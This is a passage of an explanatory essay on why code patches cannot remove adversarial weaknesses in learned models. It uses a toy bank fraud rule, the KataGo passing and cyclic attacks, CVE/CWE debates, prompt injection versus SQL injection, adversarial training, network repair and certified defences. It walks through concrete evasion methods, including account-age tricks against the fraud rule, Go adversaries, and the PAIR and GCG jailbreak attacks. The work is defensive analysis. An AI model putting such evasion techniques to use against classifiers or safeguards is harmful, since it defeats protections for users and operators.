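ECE under attack ≤ 0.9 × (1 − 0.70) + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.365

Without certificates, the limit for ten classes was 0.91. The improvement is real, but an error of 0.365 would still make the scores nearly useless for a gate. The guarantee is also an average over the chosen images, and it does not cover changes larger than the set distance.

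### Robust conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer and its confidence with a set of possible answers. The method guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It starts with n labelled examples that played no part in training. For each example, the error score is

s(x, y) = 1 − (probability that the rule gives to the correct answer y)

When the n scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold τ for a guarantee of 1 − α is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. The prediction set for a new input contains every answer with a score of at most τ. If the new input comes from the same source as the n examples, the set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even if the rule is badly calibrated, because the guarantee depends only on where the new score falls among the old ones.

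With 99 past payments and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.6, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.4. A payment with an 80% probability of fraud gets the set {fraud}, and the bank blocks it. A payment with a 55% probability of fraud gets both answers and goes to review.

An attacker can break this guarantee by changing the input until the right answer's score rises above τ. Robust conformal prediction allows for that in advance. Suppose no permitted change can raise any score by more than M. If the original score was at most τ, then after the attack

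s(x′, y) ≤ s(x, y) + M ≤ τ + M

A set that accepts scores up to τ + M therefore still contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. Proving a value for M is the difficult part. One way to do it is to average over noisy copies, as in certified calibration.

Like calibration, this guarantee is an average over the usual mix of inputs, so a thief who seeks out nine-year-old accounts can evade it without altering any payment. The guarantee is also useful only if M is small. M can be small for slight changes to an image's pixels, but in *JevBreak* added text raised the probabilities of wrong answers to 0.84 and higher. If M is that large, the set will contain nearly every possible answer.

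A robust set does not protect the reviewers either. If M is 0.25 for the bank's rule, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.85, and every answer with a probability of at least 0.15 enters the set. Even without an attack, the bank would then have to review every payment with a fraud probability between 15% and 85%, instead of between 40% and 60%.

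## Why a code patch does not remove the weakness

Suppose the bank learns about the thefts from old accounts and wants to stop them without changing the weights in its fraud rule. A programmer adds one line to the surrounding software so that any payment above 2,500 dollars from an account more than eight years old goes to staff for review. The 3,000-dollar theft from a nine-year-old account now goes to them.

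A thief can get around this line with an account that is 7.9 years old. For the same 3,000-dollar theft, the rule gives z = 6 − 7.9 − 1 = −2.9, which is a fraud probability of 0.052. Its confidence that the payment is legitimate is therefore 94.8%, enough to pass the 90% gate. A thief who has only the nine-year-old account can request exactly 2,500 dollars, which gives z = −5, and still get all but 500 dollars of the original amount. Meanwhile, staff have to review every large payment by an honest customer with an old account.

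The new line is a code patch, a change to the program around a learned rule that leaves its fitted parameters as they were. The argument that code patches can't remove edge cases and misplaced confidence has five premises:

1. A patch corrects a departure from a specification, at a place in the program that someone has located.
2. A learned rule has no full specification of correct outputs.
3. Its errors lie in many parameters, which also produce its correct answers.
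4. Code around the rule can therefore block only the failures that someone can describe.
5. The remaining failures are too many to list, and cheap enough for an attacker to find.

All five need some qualification.

### Specifications and faulty parts

In ordinary software, one wrong output proves there is a bug, because the specification is a hard rule. Developers expect learned models to make occasional mistakes, as *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) points out, so one wrong decision about a payment doesn't show that anything is broken. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes the related difficulty that models have no distinct exploited and non-exploited states. For example, the bank's rule runs the same arithmetic on a theft as on an honest payment.

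Security teams don't need a specification of every output to identify a vulnerability, though. Spring and colleagues define a vulnerability as conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an implicit one. "Nobody may spend another customer's money" is such a policy, and the theft violates it regardless of how the rule works. The same researchers distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the impact but leaves the flaw in place. The bank's new line of code is a mitigation because the formula that approved the theft is still running. The premise that a patch corrects a departure someone has located is true of fixes, but people often call mitigations patches too.

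Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, agree that missing specifications set machine learning apart from other software. But because engineers already work with weak and wrong specifications, they conclude that the problems are "not fundamentally new". Go is an even clearer exception to the idea that machine learning lacks specifications. Its rules determine who has won any finished game and so, in principle, the best move in every position. But there are about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can work those moves out. KataGo's developers therefore had a complete specification of winning and no practical way to check individual moves against it.

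A thief and an honest customer can each send 3,000 dollars from a nine-year-old account. The bank's rule uses only the payment amount and the account's age, which are the same in both cases, so it treats the two payments alike. No patch can get both right unless it uses other information.

The fraud rule also shows why it can be hard to identify the faulty part, since the weight on account age that caused the error also produced correct approvals. Halving that weight gives z = 2a − 0.5t − 1. The bank would then block the 3,000-dollar theft from the nine-year-old account, which has z = 0.5. But it would also block an honest 2,000-dollar payment from a five-year-old account, because z for that payment rises from −2 to 0.5.

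In large networks, errors may be more concentrated than this suggests. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two Go positions that differed by one stone. One contained a complete ring of the kind that the cyclic attack exploits, and in the other the ring had a gap. The activity was fairly similar in layer 25 but differed strongly in layer 26, though only in a few channels (the separate grids of numbers that a layer produces). Retraining KataGo on ring positions changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

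Part of the error may therefore lie in particular channels of KataGo's network. A programmer still couldn't fix it like a faulty line of code, because the values in a channel depend on weights throughout the earlier layers, and the same channels may matter in positions that KataGo judges correctly. The researchers also knew where to look only because they had already found the attack.

### The passing attack on KataGo

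Before the cyclic attack, Wang and colleagues found a simpler one, which they then patched. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, empty territory generally counts for a player only if the opponent has no stones in it. The adversary took one corner of the board and left stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed as if the game were won. The adversary then passed too, and the stray stones cancelled KataGo's territory while the adversary's corner counted in full.

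This attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training it took 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. When KataGo looked ahead using just eight visits per move, the attack won only 15% of games. Its win rate at that setting rose to 88% with a method that simulated KataGo's search, which required more computation.

KataGo lost under rules that it had trained on and that the researchers had configured it to use. Some people suspected that it had passed as a human might in the same position, since human players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. KataGo has optional features for playing that way, but the researchers had switched them off.

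They then changed KataGo's code but not its network. After the tree search, the new code sets the probability of passing to zero unless KataGo has no legal moves left outside its own "pass-alive" territory. The groups that hold this territory could never be captured, even if the opponent played any number of moves in a row. The code also stops KataGo from playing inside that territory, since it might otherwise fill in its own safe areas before it is allowed to pass.

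The passing attack lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. When the researchers repeated the same kind of search against it, they found the cyclic attack. The table shows win rates against KataGo playing without search.

| Version of KataGo | Passing attack | Cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 99.9% | 100% (1,000 games) |
| Patched | 0% (1,000 games) | 100% (1,048 games) |

The patch stopped one attack, but the cyclic attack works with or without it, with no measurable difference. The weakness must therefore have been in the network before the patch, and the first search had found an easier attack.

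Finding the cyclic attack took about 11 times as many games and 109 times as much computation as finding the passing attack. Those ratios overstate the effect of the patch, because the researchers also trained the cyclic adversary against versions of KataGo that searched deeply, which they hadn't done with the passing adversary.

The patch also created a new weakness. In a position called a seki, whoever plays first in a contested area loses stones there, so both players should leave it alone. When nothing else is worth playing, the right move is to pass, which the patch usually forbids. In one such position, unpatched KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points. Patched KataGo had to play in the seki, so it lost its stones there, leaving White ahead by 25.5 points. Another adversary learned to set up these positions repeatedly against the patched program, although it lost to the unpatched one.

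### Why one failure could be written down

The passing attack depends on a single action, and KataGo's code can check exactly when that action is safe. It does this with an algorithm for pass-alive groups, which Benson published in 1976 and KataGo already contained. Waiting too long to pass also does little harm in most games. The patched program was only slightly weaker than the unpatched one, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it without search and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits per move.

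A code patch can't stop the cyclic attack by forbidding a single action. Code could easily recognise a ring of connected stones, but forming a ring isn't a mistake in itself. Whether the ring is in danger depends on future moves, because the opponent must finish surrounding it before it escapes or captures something. A rule against all rings would probably make KataGo give up sound captures, and a rule against only the rings in danger would require the judgement that the network gets wrong. The results page *Early adversarial training* contrasts the passing exploit, which the researchers could patch by hand, with the cyclic one, which KataGo's creator tried to remove by retraining.

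The difference between stopping accidents and stopping attackers can be written as a formula. Let S be the set of inputs that the new code recognises, and let h(x) be the decision it makes for them. The patched rule is

g(x) = h(x) if x is in S, and f(x) otherwise

Suppose f fails on 1,000 equally common inputs, and the patch corrects 990 of them without causing new errors. Accidental failures drop by 99%. But if an attacker can submit any of the 1,000, they can still use one of the remaining ten, so the error rate under attack is unchanged, although those ten are harder to find.

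The claim that failures are too many to list is false for a rule as small as the bank's. With two features, an analyst can draw the whole boundary on paper, see that old accounts get generous limits, and rewrite the rule by hand. Nobody can draw the boundary of a rule with thousands of features, or check KataGo's answer in every position. The claim therefore depends on the size of the input space, not on whether the rule was learned.

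### A vulnerability note about an algorithm

In March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published note VU#425163, which described the problem as a security flaw in gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces its error. According to the note, an attacker who can influence the inputs to a classifier trained this way can force it to make arbitrary misclassifications. Known attacks took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

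The note's formal version is that, for a fitted network and an input x with label y, it is possible to find an x′ that differs from x by less than some arbitrary ε and that the network gives an arbitrarily different label y′. This is too strong if "arbitrary" means that ε can be as small as anyone likes. The fraud rule, a network with a single unit, is a counterexample. Its weights are 2 and −1, so changing each feature by at most δ changes the logit by at most 3δ. The theft with z = 4 therefore keeps its label unless δ is at least 4/3, which means a change of about 1,333 dollars and 16 months.

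The same reasoning covers much larger networks. Let m be the lead of the highest logit over the next highest at x, and suppose that a change of size δ can reduce any such lead by at most L × δ. Then no change smaller than

m / L

can alter the label. ReLU networks have a finite L, so any input that the network classifies with a strict lead has some safe distance around it. For a large image network such as GoogLeNet, L can be so big that the distance is too small to matter. The formal claim is therefore wrong as a theorem, though close to the truth for many photographs.

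The note may also overstate the role of gradient descent. Attacks also got past the random-forest fraud detector and the naive Bayes spam filter, and neither kind of model normally uses gradient descent. CERT/CC did acknowledge that other learning systems have their own flaws, and it limited the note to models trained by gradient descent.

CERT/CC knew of no "specific practical solution". Its general advice was to train the model on attack inputs, which makes attacks much harder but doesn't guarantee safety, and to add the layers of protection that any software needs. It also warned that patching the code to preprocess inputs or hide the gradient doesn't work against an attacker who knows about the defence.

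### Catalogues built for patches

Security teams track software flaws through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each known flaw an identifier. A scanner finds which machines have the flaw, and the owner installs the vendor's patch. Spring and colleagues, some of whom also wrote VU#425163, asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning got identifiers too.

The researchers first imagined a CVE identifier for gradient descent itself. The CVE programme's rules seemed to require one, because products share a single identifier if they use an algorithm that nobody can use securely, and the researchers knew of no secure way to train a model by gradient descent. The usual severity score was the maximum, 10.0, since an attacker might act remotely, automatically and without logging in, and in the worst case could crash a car. The researchers doubted that this score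 was reasonable and suspected that the scoring system was at fault.

Several of the centre's own analysts still objected to the entry. Many organisations have to fix every flaw on the CVE list promptly, and this one would have stayed open indefinitely. No vendor owns gradient descent, and not every model that uses it takes inputs from attackers. The analysts preferred to call the problem a weakness. A weakness is a general type of mistake, such as the buffer overflow, and particular flaws are examples of it. Spring and colleagues didn't settle the question.

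In their other thought experiment, the researchers gave identifiers to individual trained models, using the example of a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two widely used person detectors. An identifier would at least let defenders discuss concrete measures, such as requiring uniforms or switching to infrared cameras, for which a deceptive pattern is harder to make. But none of these measures corrects the detector, and the researchers wrote that "we do not know what lines of code to change".

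The CVE list may already contain one flaw of this kind, CVE-2019-8760 in Apple's Face ID. Apple dealt with it by "improving Face ID machine learning models", not by patching code. So a vendor can sometimes respond to a model flaw through the normal process. Apple published no details, so outsiders can't tell how many related failures the new models still had.

MITRE, the US non-profit organisation that maintains the separate list of weaknesses, has included this problem since 2018. Its entry, *CWE-1039*, covers products that use machine learning to recognise complex inputs but don't properly detect or handle inputs that someone has modified to cause a wrong answer. MITRE attributes the weakness to "choices made during optimization" and not to another coding mistake. Its suggested mitigations include changing the model, for example by training it on attack inputs, and having a human review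 cases where confidence is unusual, although an attacker can manipulate confidence too. MITRE also recommends cleaning or transforming inputs, but this kind of defence fails against an informed attacker, according to VU#425163.

Specialists still disagree about how to classify such flaws. The CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey on when to assign identifiers to AI flaws. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) covers security flaws in software the company distributes, but not jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) or hallucinations.

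Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of security flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among the policies that addressed a given problem, 80% accepted reports of adversarial examples, 71% accepted prompt injection and 27% accepted jailbreaks. They also describe the view that a product has a vulnerability if an attacker obtains secret data from it, whether the cause was a database command or a language model. That is a sensible way to decide which reports to accept, but it doesn't give the vendor anything to patch.

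### Prompt injection and SQL injection

SQL injection is a weakness that a code patch can remove completely. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes a customer's text straight into a command, an attacker can write text that the database carries out as part of the command. With a parameterised query, the website marks the customer's text as data, and the database never treats it as a command. Programmers don't have to list the possible attacks, because the patch also stops those that nobody has thought of yet.

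A patch for prompt injection has no built-in boundary to enforce, because a language model receives the developer's instructions and the attacker's text as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of it. A database, by contrast, handles commands differently from data. For this reason, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that it is dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, even though both get a system to treat someone else's text as an instruction.

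Developers can mark the untrusted text or train the model to prioritise certain instructions, and both make attacks harder. Blocking known phrases is weaker, because an attacker has endless ways to reword a request. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as fully as parameterised queries stop SQL injection. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that outsiders can always trick into misusing its privileges.

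This argument applies to current language models and doesn't prove that every possible model must have the flaw. A future design might keep instructions and data apart, but that would require a different model, and patching the surrounding program doesn't change the model.

Such a boundary would not stop the other attacks on learned rules. The thief's payment contains no instructions, and neither does a strange Go position or an essay that someone has edited to score well with an automated judge. In each case, the model correctly treats the input as data and still gets the answer wrong.

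SQL injection also shows that a complete repair can take years to spread. Researchers first described the attack in the 1990s, but according to David C it peaked around 2010, when many websites still hadn't adopted the known defences. It is now rare. Until people install the patch, a patchable flaw can therefore do more damage than an unpatchable one.

### Design flaws in ordinary software

Conventional software also has flaws that patches to individual programs can't remove. MD5 is a procedure for turning a file into a short fingerprint, and by 2008 attackers could in practice produce two files with the same fingerprint. Even a program that carried out MD5 perfectly had this flaw, because the flaw was in the procedure. The encryption standard DES and a version of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, had weaknesses of the same kind. Spring and colleagues use these cases as precedents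 for VU#425163.

As this objection shows, some written systems, like learned rules, need a new design rather than a patch. The difference is whether a secure replacement exists. Developers could replace MD5 with stronger fingerprinting procedures. Spring and colleagues also consider floating-point arithmetic, the way computers store and round decimal numbers. It has well-known errors, but programmers know how to use it safely. In 2020, the researchers knew of no equivalent for models trained by gradient descent.

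Flaws in conventional algorithms were also rarer. The most recent one they could cite dated from 2008, whereas they considered every trained model vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. An organisation can replace one broken algorithm as an emergency, but it can't keep up that response for years across every model it uses.

### Bugs in the code around a model

MITRE notes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities come down to ordinary software weaknesses. Its April 2026 list, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, has 17 entries, of which only four are specific to AI. The other 13, such as missing permission checks, occur in all kinds of software. Some model files, for instance, can contain code that runs as soon as a program loads them. A safer file format removes that danger without changing the model's answers.

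In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA's security team argues that when an adversarial example fools a classifier, the model has applied its parameters as trained, and the fault lies with the application that failed to detect or limit the hostile input. The team compares this to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the application is at fault. The one exception it considers is a deliberately poisoned model, because the compromised weights are then a specific thing to track.

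NVIDIA is right that an application can limit who queries a model and how much detail the answers reveal. The comparison fails when the application has to recognise hostile inputs. An application can use SQL's grammar to separate commands from data, but no grammar separates the thief's 3,000-dollar payment from an honest customer's. The application would have to solve the same problem the bank gave the learned rule. NVIDIA also accepts that susceptibility to such inputs is a general property of machine-learning systems, so it thinks this susceptibility doesn't belong on a list of fixable flaws.

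A developer can often tell the two kinds of fault apart by giving the input directly to the model, in the right format and without the rest of the program. If a wrong decision came from passing amounts in the wrong units, it disappears in this test, and a code patch will fix it. The theft from the nine-year-old account still gets z = −4 in this test, so that fault is in the learned rule.

### When a narrow patch is worth having

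A patch can be useful without removing every failure. KataGo's passing rule barely weakened its play and stopped an attack that had won nearly every game. It also seems to have stopped attacks the researchers weren't targeting. A simple program that mostly played along the edge of the board had won almost half its games as White against unpatched KataGo, but did badly against the patched version. The patch was clearly worth installing for anyone running KataGo without search.

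The bank's patch is harder to judge. Without the confidence gate, the thief with five cards could take 15,000 dollars. The new line cuts the nine-year-old account's payment from 5,000 dollars to 2,500 and doesn't affect the other four, so the total falls to 12,500. Whether that justifies the extra reviews depends on how many honest customers make large payments from old accounts. If most thieves are copying a method they read about and won't look for a new one, the patch may save much more than it does in this example.

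Developers can mistake blocking an attack for repairing the model. Cylance declared its antivirus flaw "fully remediated" while outside experts still expected similar attacks to work. A patch also needs testing for new failures, as the seki positions show. A new model needs the same testing, because an update to the decision model JEV removed some failures and introduced others.

The most effective patches in these cases define what is allowed instead of describing attacks. KataGo's rule sets out when passing is safe, and a parameterised query fixes in advance which text can act as a command. Code can therefore block even failures that no one can describe, by restricting a system to actions that someone can check. The bank could send every payment above 500 dollars to review, whatever the learned rule's output. The thief would then get at most 2,500 dollars from one payment on each of the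 five cards, however wrong the rule was and however high its confidence. But the bank would also have to review every honest payment above 500 dollars, and it adopted a learned rule partly to avoid that work.

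## What retraining, model repair and mathematical guarantees achieve

The bank can change the fraud rule's weights instead of patching the code around the rule. It could add thefts from old accounts to the training records, label them as fraud and retrain the rule. But those records would only include thefts that have already happened. In adversarial training, the developer runs attacks on the rule during training and trains it to respond to them correctly.

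### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training looks for

minimum over θ of: average over (x, y) of: maximum over x′ in A(x) of: loss(θ, x′, y)

Here A(x) is again the set of inputs an attacker could submit in place of x. The maximum represents the attacker choosing the worst input for the current parameters, and the minimum represents the developer adjusting the parameters in response. Training alternates between the two. The program keeps the parameters fixed and searches near each example for an x′ with high loss, usually by projected gradient descent. Then it keeps those inputs fixed and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on them.

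Each step of the search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten search steps per example takes about eleven times as much as ordinary training.

The worst change to a linear rule's input always shifts the logit by ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), so no search is needed to find it. Adversarial training is then equivalent to ordinary training with every example's margin reduced by that amount, which favours rules with smaller weights.

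A neural network has no such formula, so the program trains on whatever attack its search finds, and a better search may find a more damaging one. The developer also has to choose A(x), and a network trained only on faint pixel changes has not been trained on stickers. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified defences, observes that defences typically counter specific attacks and don't resist others. One of its examples is training on one-step attacks, which led attackers to use several steps.

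Language models show a similar pattern. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training an attacking model and a defending model against each other, with a focus on readable prompts. For one defended model, the success rate of PAIR, an attack that writes readable prompts, fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. The success rate of GCG, an attack that uses gradients and often produces gibberish, fell only from 61.6% to 25.3%. A rival training method did slightly better against GCG (23.4%) but much worse against PAIR (37.2%).

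### Results on image benchmarks

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, allows an attacker to change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by up to 4/255 on ImageNet. Going into 2025, the leading networks correctly classified about 74% of images under attack on CIFAR-10, 43% on CIFAR-100 and 60% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network classified about 94% correctly without an attack, so an attacker could still make it misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right.

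That network came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), in which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues studied how robust accuracy grows with computing power. They predicted that it would level off at around 90% on CIFAR-10, and considered it impractical to get much closer to that level through scale alone. They estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because some of the attacked images no longer match their labels. Faults in the benchmark therefore explain part of the network's remaining error, but most of the gap between 74% and 90% has other causes.

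Making a network resist attacks can also lower its ordinary accuracy, as in the calibration tests by Obadinma and colleagues, because the network has to stop using fragile features that help it on normal photographs.

### Retraining KataGo

Robustness should be easier to achieve in Go. The program already plays far better than people, the attacker can only make legal moves, and playing well against an attacker doesn't conflict with playing well in general. The cyclic attack also gave developers a clear weakness to fix, a ring-shaped trap that a novice can learn to avoid.

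KataGo's developers started training against the trap in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its practice games began from hand-written positions with a ring in danger, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary. The researchers then trained the adversary further against this version, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence, and it won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy.

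The researchers give no search depth for the 92%. Win rates at stated depths show how much the outcome depends on it:

| Defended program | Attacker | KataGo-style search per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 visits | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
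| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
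| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack was new and did not involve rings. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, predicting that it will capture one back. Go's superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position, and the adversary arranges the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. A group of the adversary's stones that should have died then survives. A KataGo developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same whichever version of the superko rule applied. The choice of version almost never matters in Go, so training did little to teach the network when it does.

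In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and the retrained cyclic attack to its training. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the cyclic attack's from 65% to 3% at 4,096. The researchers then trained an older cyclic adversary against the May network for another 293 days of computation on a single V100 graphics processor. KataGo's own training had taken the equivalent of 41,511 such days. The additional training produced the attack with the larger ring, which won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

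### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues automated this exchange. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and 82% against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against, though it still lost an occasional game to them.

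The researchers also trained a new attacker from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and gave it no access to any of the intermediate programs. It found another version of the ring trap and won 81% of games at 512 visits. A second new attacker won 91%.

Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many rounds the researchers could run. The final program was also weaker at ordinary Go than the KataGo network from before the nine rounds, which beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

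The defence helped when the program searched deeply. The new attacker's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, a drop also reported in *Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page of sample games. The original adversary had won 97% of games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. Further training barely helped the new attacker at that depth. But the ninth-round attacker, which had trained for much longer, still won 42% at 65,536 visits, so attacks against deeper search took more computation but remained possible.

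Some of the new attacks were also harder for people to copy. According to the results page *Positional adversarial training*, the team's Go expert failed more than 20 times before beating the December 2023 network with its cyclic attack at 512 visits. The expert could use the gift attack only when KataGo used one visit per move. The larger ring was much easier, and the expert won with it at 4,096 visits after two failures.

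Learning about some rings did not protect KataGo from others. Its developer's explanation is that rings vary enormously, in ways such as their size, how much room the stones have left, and whether the group inside is alive. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them. Rings are rare in self-play, and lessons from other fights don't carry over well enough. An attacker needs only one kind of ring that KataGo misjudges and has little reason to look for the rest.

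### A different kind of network

KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's creator suspected that this led the program to evaluate groups by a local method that failed on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a Go program on a vision transformer, in which every point on the board can use information directly from every other point. They estimate that, at 32,768 visits, it played at the level of the best humans.

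The original adversary, which had not been trained against this program, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. In total, training the adversary took more than four times as much compute as training the transformer, but most of that went into creating the original adversary. The further training took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer. A human can also beat the program this way, as the Go expert did at 65,536 visits in a game on the project's *Vision transformer* page.

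The weakness can therefore occur without convolution. The researchers suspect that self-play causes it, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn about rings. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a more hopeful result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. They started 720 games from openings that already contained a ring. The original adversary's attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. The mixed network seems to handle rings better, but the adversary had not been trained against it, and KataGo's defence also looked perfect before an adversary was trained against it.

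In August 2026, KataGo's training site announced that its main run was moving to transformers, which it describes as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, and such players almost never make rings, so higher ratings don't show that the weakness has gone.

Matches against strong humans don't show whether KataGo can resist the cyclic attack either. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He won the deciding game by calm territorial play. That result measures KataGo's ordinary strength, whereas the expert who used the cyclic attack had won after giving a KataGo bot nine stones.

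### Repairing chosen outputs

Retraining does not guarantee the correct answer on any particular input. A developer who needs that guarantee can instead write down the required answers and calculate a change to the weights that produces them.

Suppose the bank wants its rule to give the 3,000-dollar theft from the nine-year-old account a logit of at least 0.5, up from −4. If the changes to the two weights and the constant are p, q and r, the requirement is

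3p + 9q + r ≥ 4.5

The smallest total change that satisfies it is q = 0.5, which gives z = 2a − 0.5t − 1. This is the same halved weight that blocked an honest 2,000-dollar payment from a five-year-old account. The bank can protect that payment by requiring its logit to stay at or below −0.5:

2p + 5q + r ≤ 1.5

Now the smallest change is q = 0.75 and r = −2.25, and the repaired rule is

z = 2a − 0.25t − 3.25

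The repaired rule classifies both payments correctly, and simple arithmetic proves it. But neither requirement covered young accounts, and the limit for a one-year-old account has risen from 1,000 dollars to 1,750. The repair helps overall, since the thief with five cards can now take 11,250 dollars instead of 15,000, but it makes thefts from young accounts more profitable.

This calculation is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. It works because the logit is a weighted sum of the quantities being changed. In a deep ReLU network, changing an early weight can also switch later units on or off, and then the logit is no longer a weighted sum of those quantities.

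*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes a repair method that uses two copies of the network. The first keeps its original weights and determines which units are on. The second computes the output with those same units on, and the repair changes only one layer of this copy. For any fixed input, the output then depends linearly on the changes, so a linear program can find the smallest repair in that layer or prove that none exists.

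The method can also cover infinitely many inputs. The repaired network is still affine within each region of inputs that share an on-off pattern, so a requirement such as "fraud scores above legitimate" holds throughout a region if it holds at every corner. The number of regions grows quickly with the number of input dimensions, so the method works best on lines and flat slices through the input space rather than on the set of all possible photographs.

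Later methods repair networks differently. REASSURE, introduced by Fu and Li in 2022, adds a small patch network that acts mainly in the region containing the faulty input, to limit side effects elsewhere. APRNN, introduced in 2023, repairs the original network's weights without needing a second copy of the network. A developer still has to test the repaired network on other inputs, because a proof about the listed requirements doesn't cover inputs outside them. For KataGo, someone would have to list the ring-shaped groups of stones that the repair should cover.

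### Certificates from a margin

A certificate guarantees that no attack within a stated distance can change an answer. The simplest kind is the safe distance m / L, where m is the answer's lead and L limits how fast a change to the input can reduce that lead. This is the distance that showed CERT/CC's formal claim to be too strong.

A useful L is hard to find. For a network of several layers, a developer can calculate the most that each layer can stretch a distance and multiply the results. (ReLU units never stretch distances, so they don't increase the product.) If each of 20 layers can double a distance, L is 2²⁰, or about a million, and a lead of 10 guarantees safety only up to a change of about 0.00001. The true safe distance may be far larger, because no single input change is likely to be stretched the maximum amount by every layer. Developers can get better certificates by training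 each layer to stretch very little, but this restricts what the network can learn.

A certificate doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. The fraud rule's answer for the nine-year-old account is "legitimate", although the payment is a theft. That answer has the same lead as the rule's answer for the one-year-old account, so it has the same safe distance of about 1,333 dollars and 16 months.

### Randomised smoothing

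In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found a certificate that doesn't require looking inside the network. They add random noise to an input many times, classify each noisy copy and return the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ in each feature.

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the leading answer to a share p of all possible noisy copies. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the classes and the attacker moves straight towards it. The boundary is then at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. Moving the input by δ reduces the leading answer's share to

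Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

This reaches one half when δ = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), so the answer can't change for any smaller δ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified distance is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

Nobody can test every noisy copy, so the developer estimates p from a sample. If all of 1,000 copies get the same answer, the developer can be 99.9% sure that p is at least 0.993, which certifies a distance of 1.23. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times the computation but raises the distance only to 1.91. More noise would increase the distance but make the images harder to classify.

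On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images against any change with a Euclidean (L2) size below 0.5. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values. A change of size 0.5 spread evenly over all of them alters each by only 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The guarantee also covers a much larger change to a single pixel, but a sticker that covers many pixels easily exceeds the 0.5 limit.

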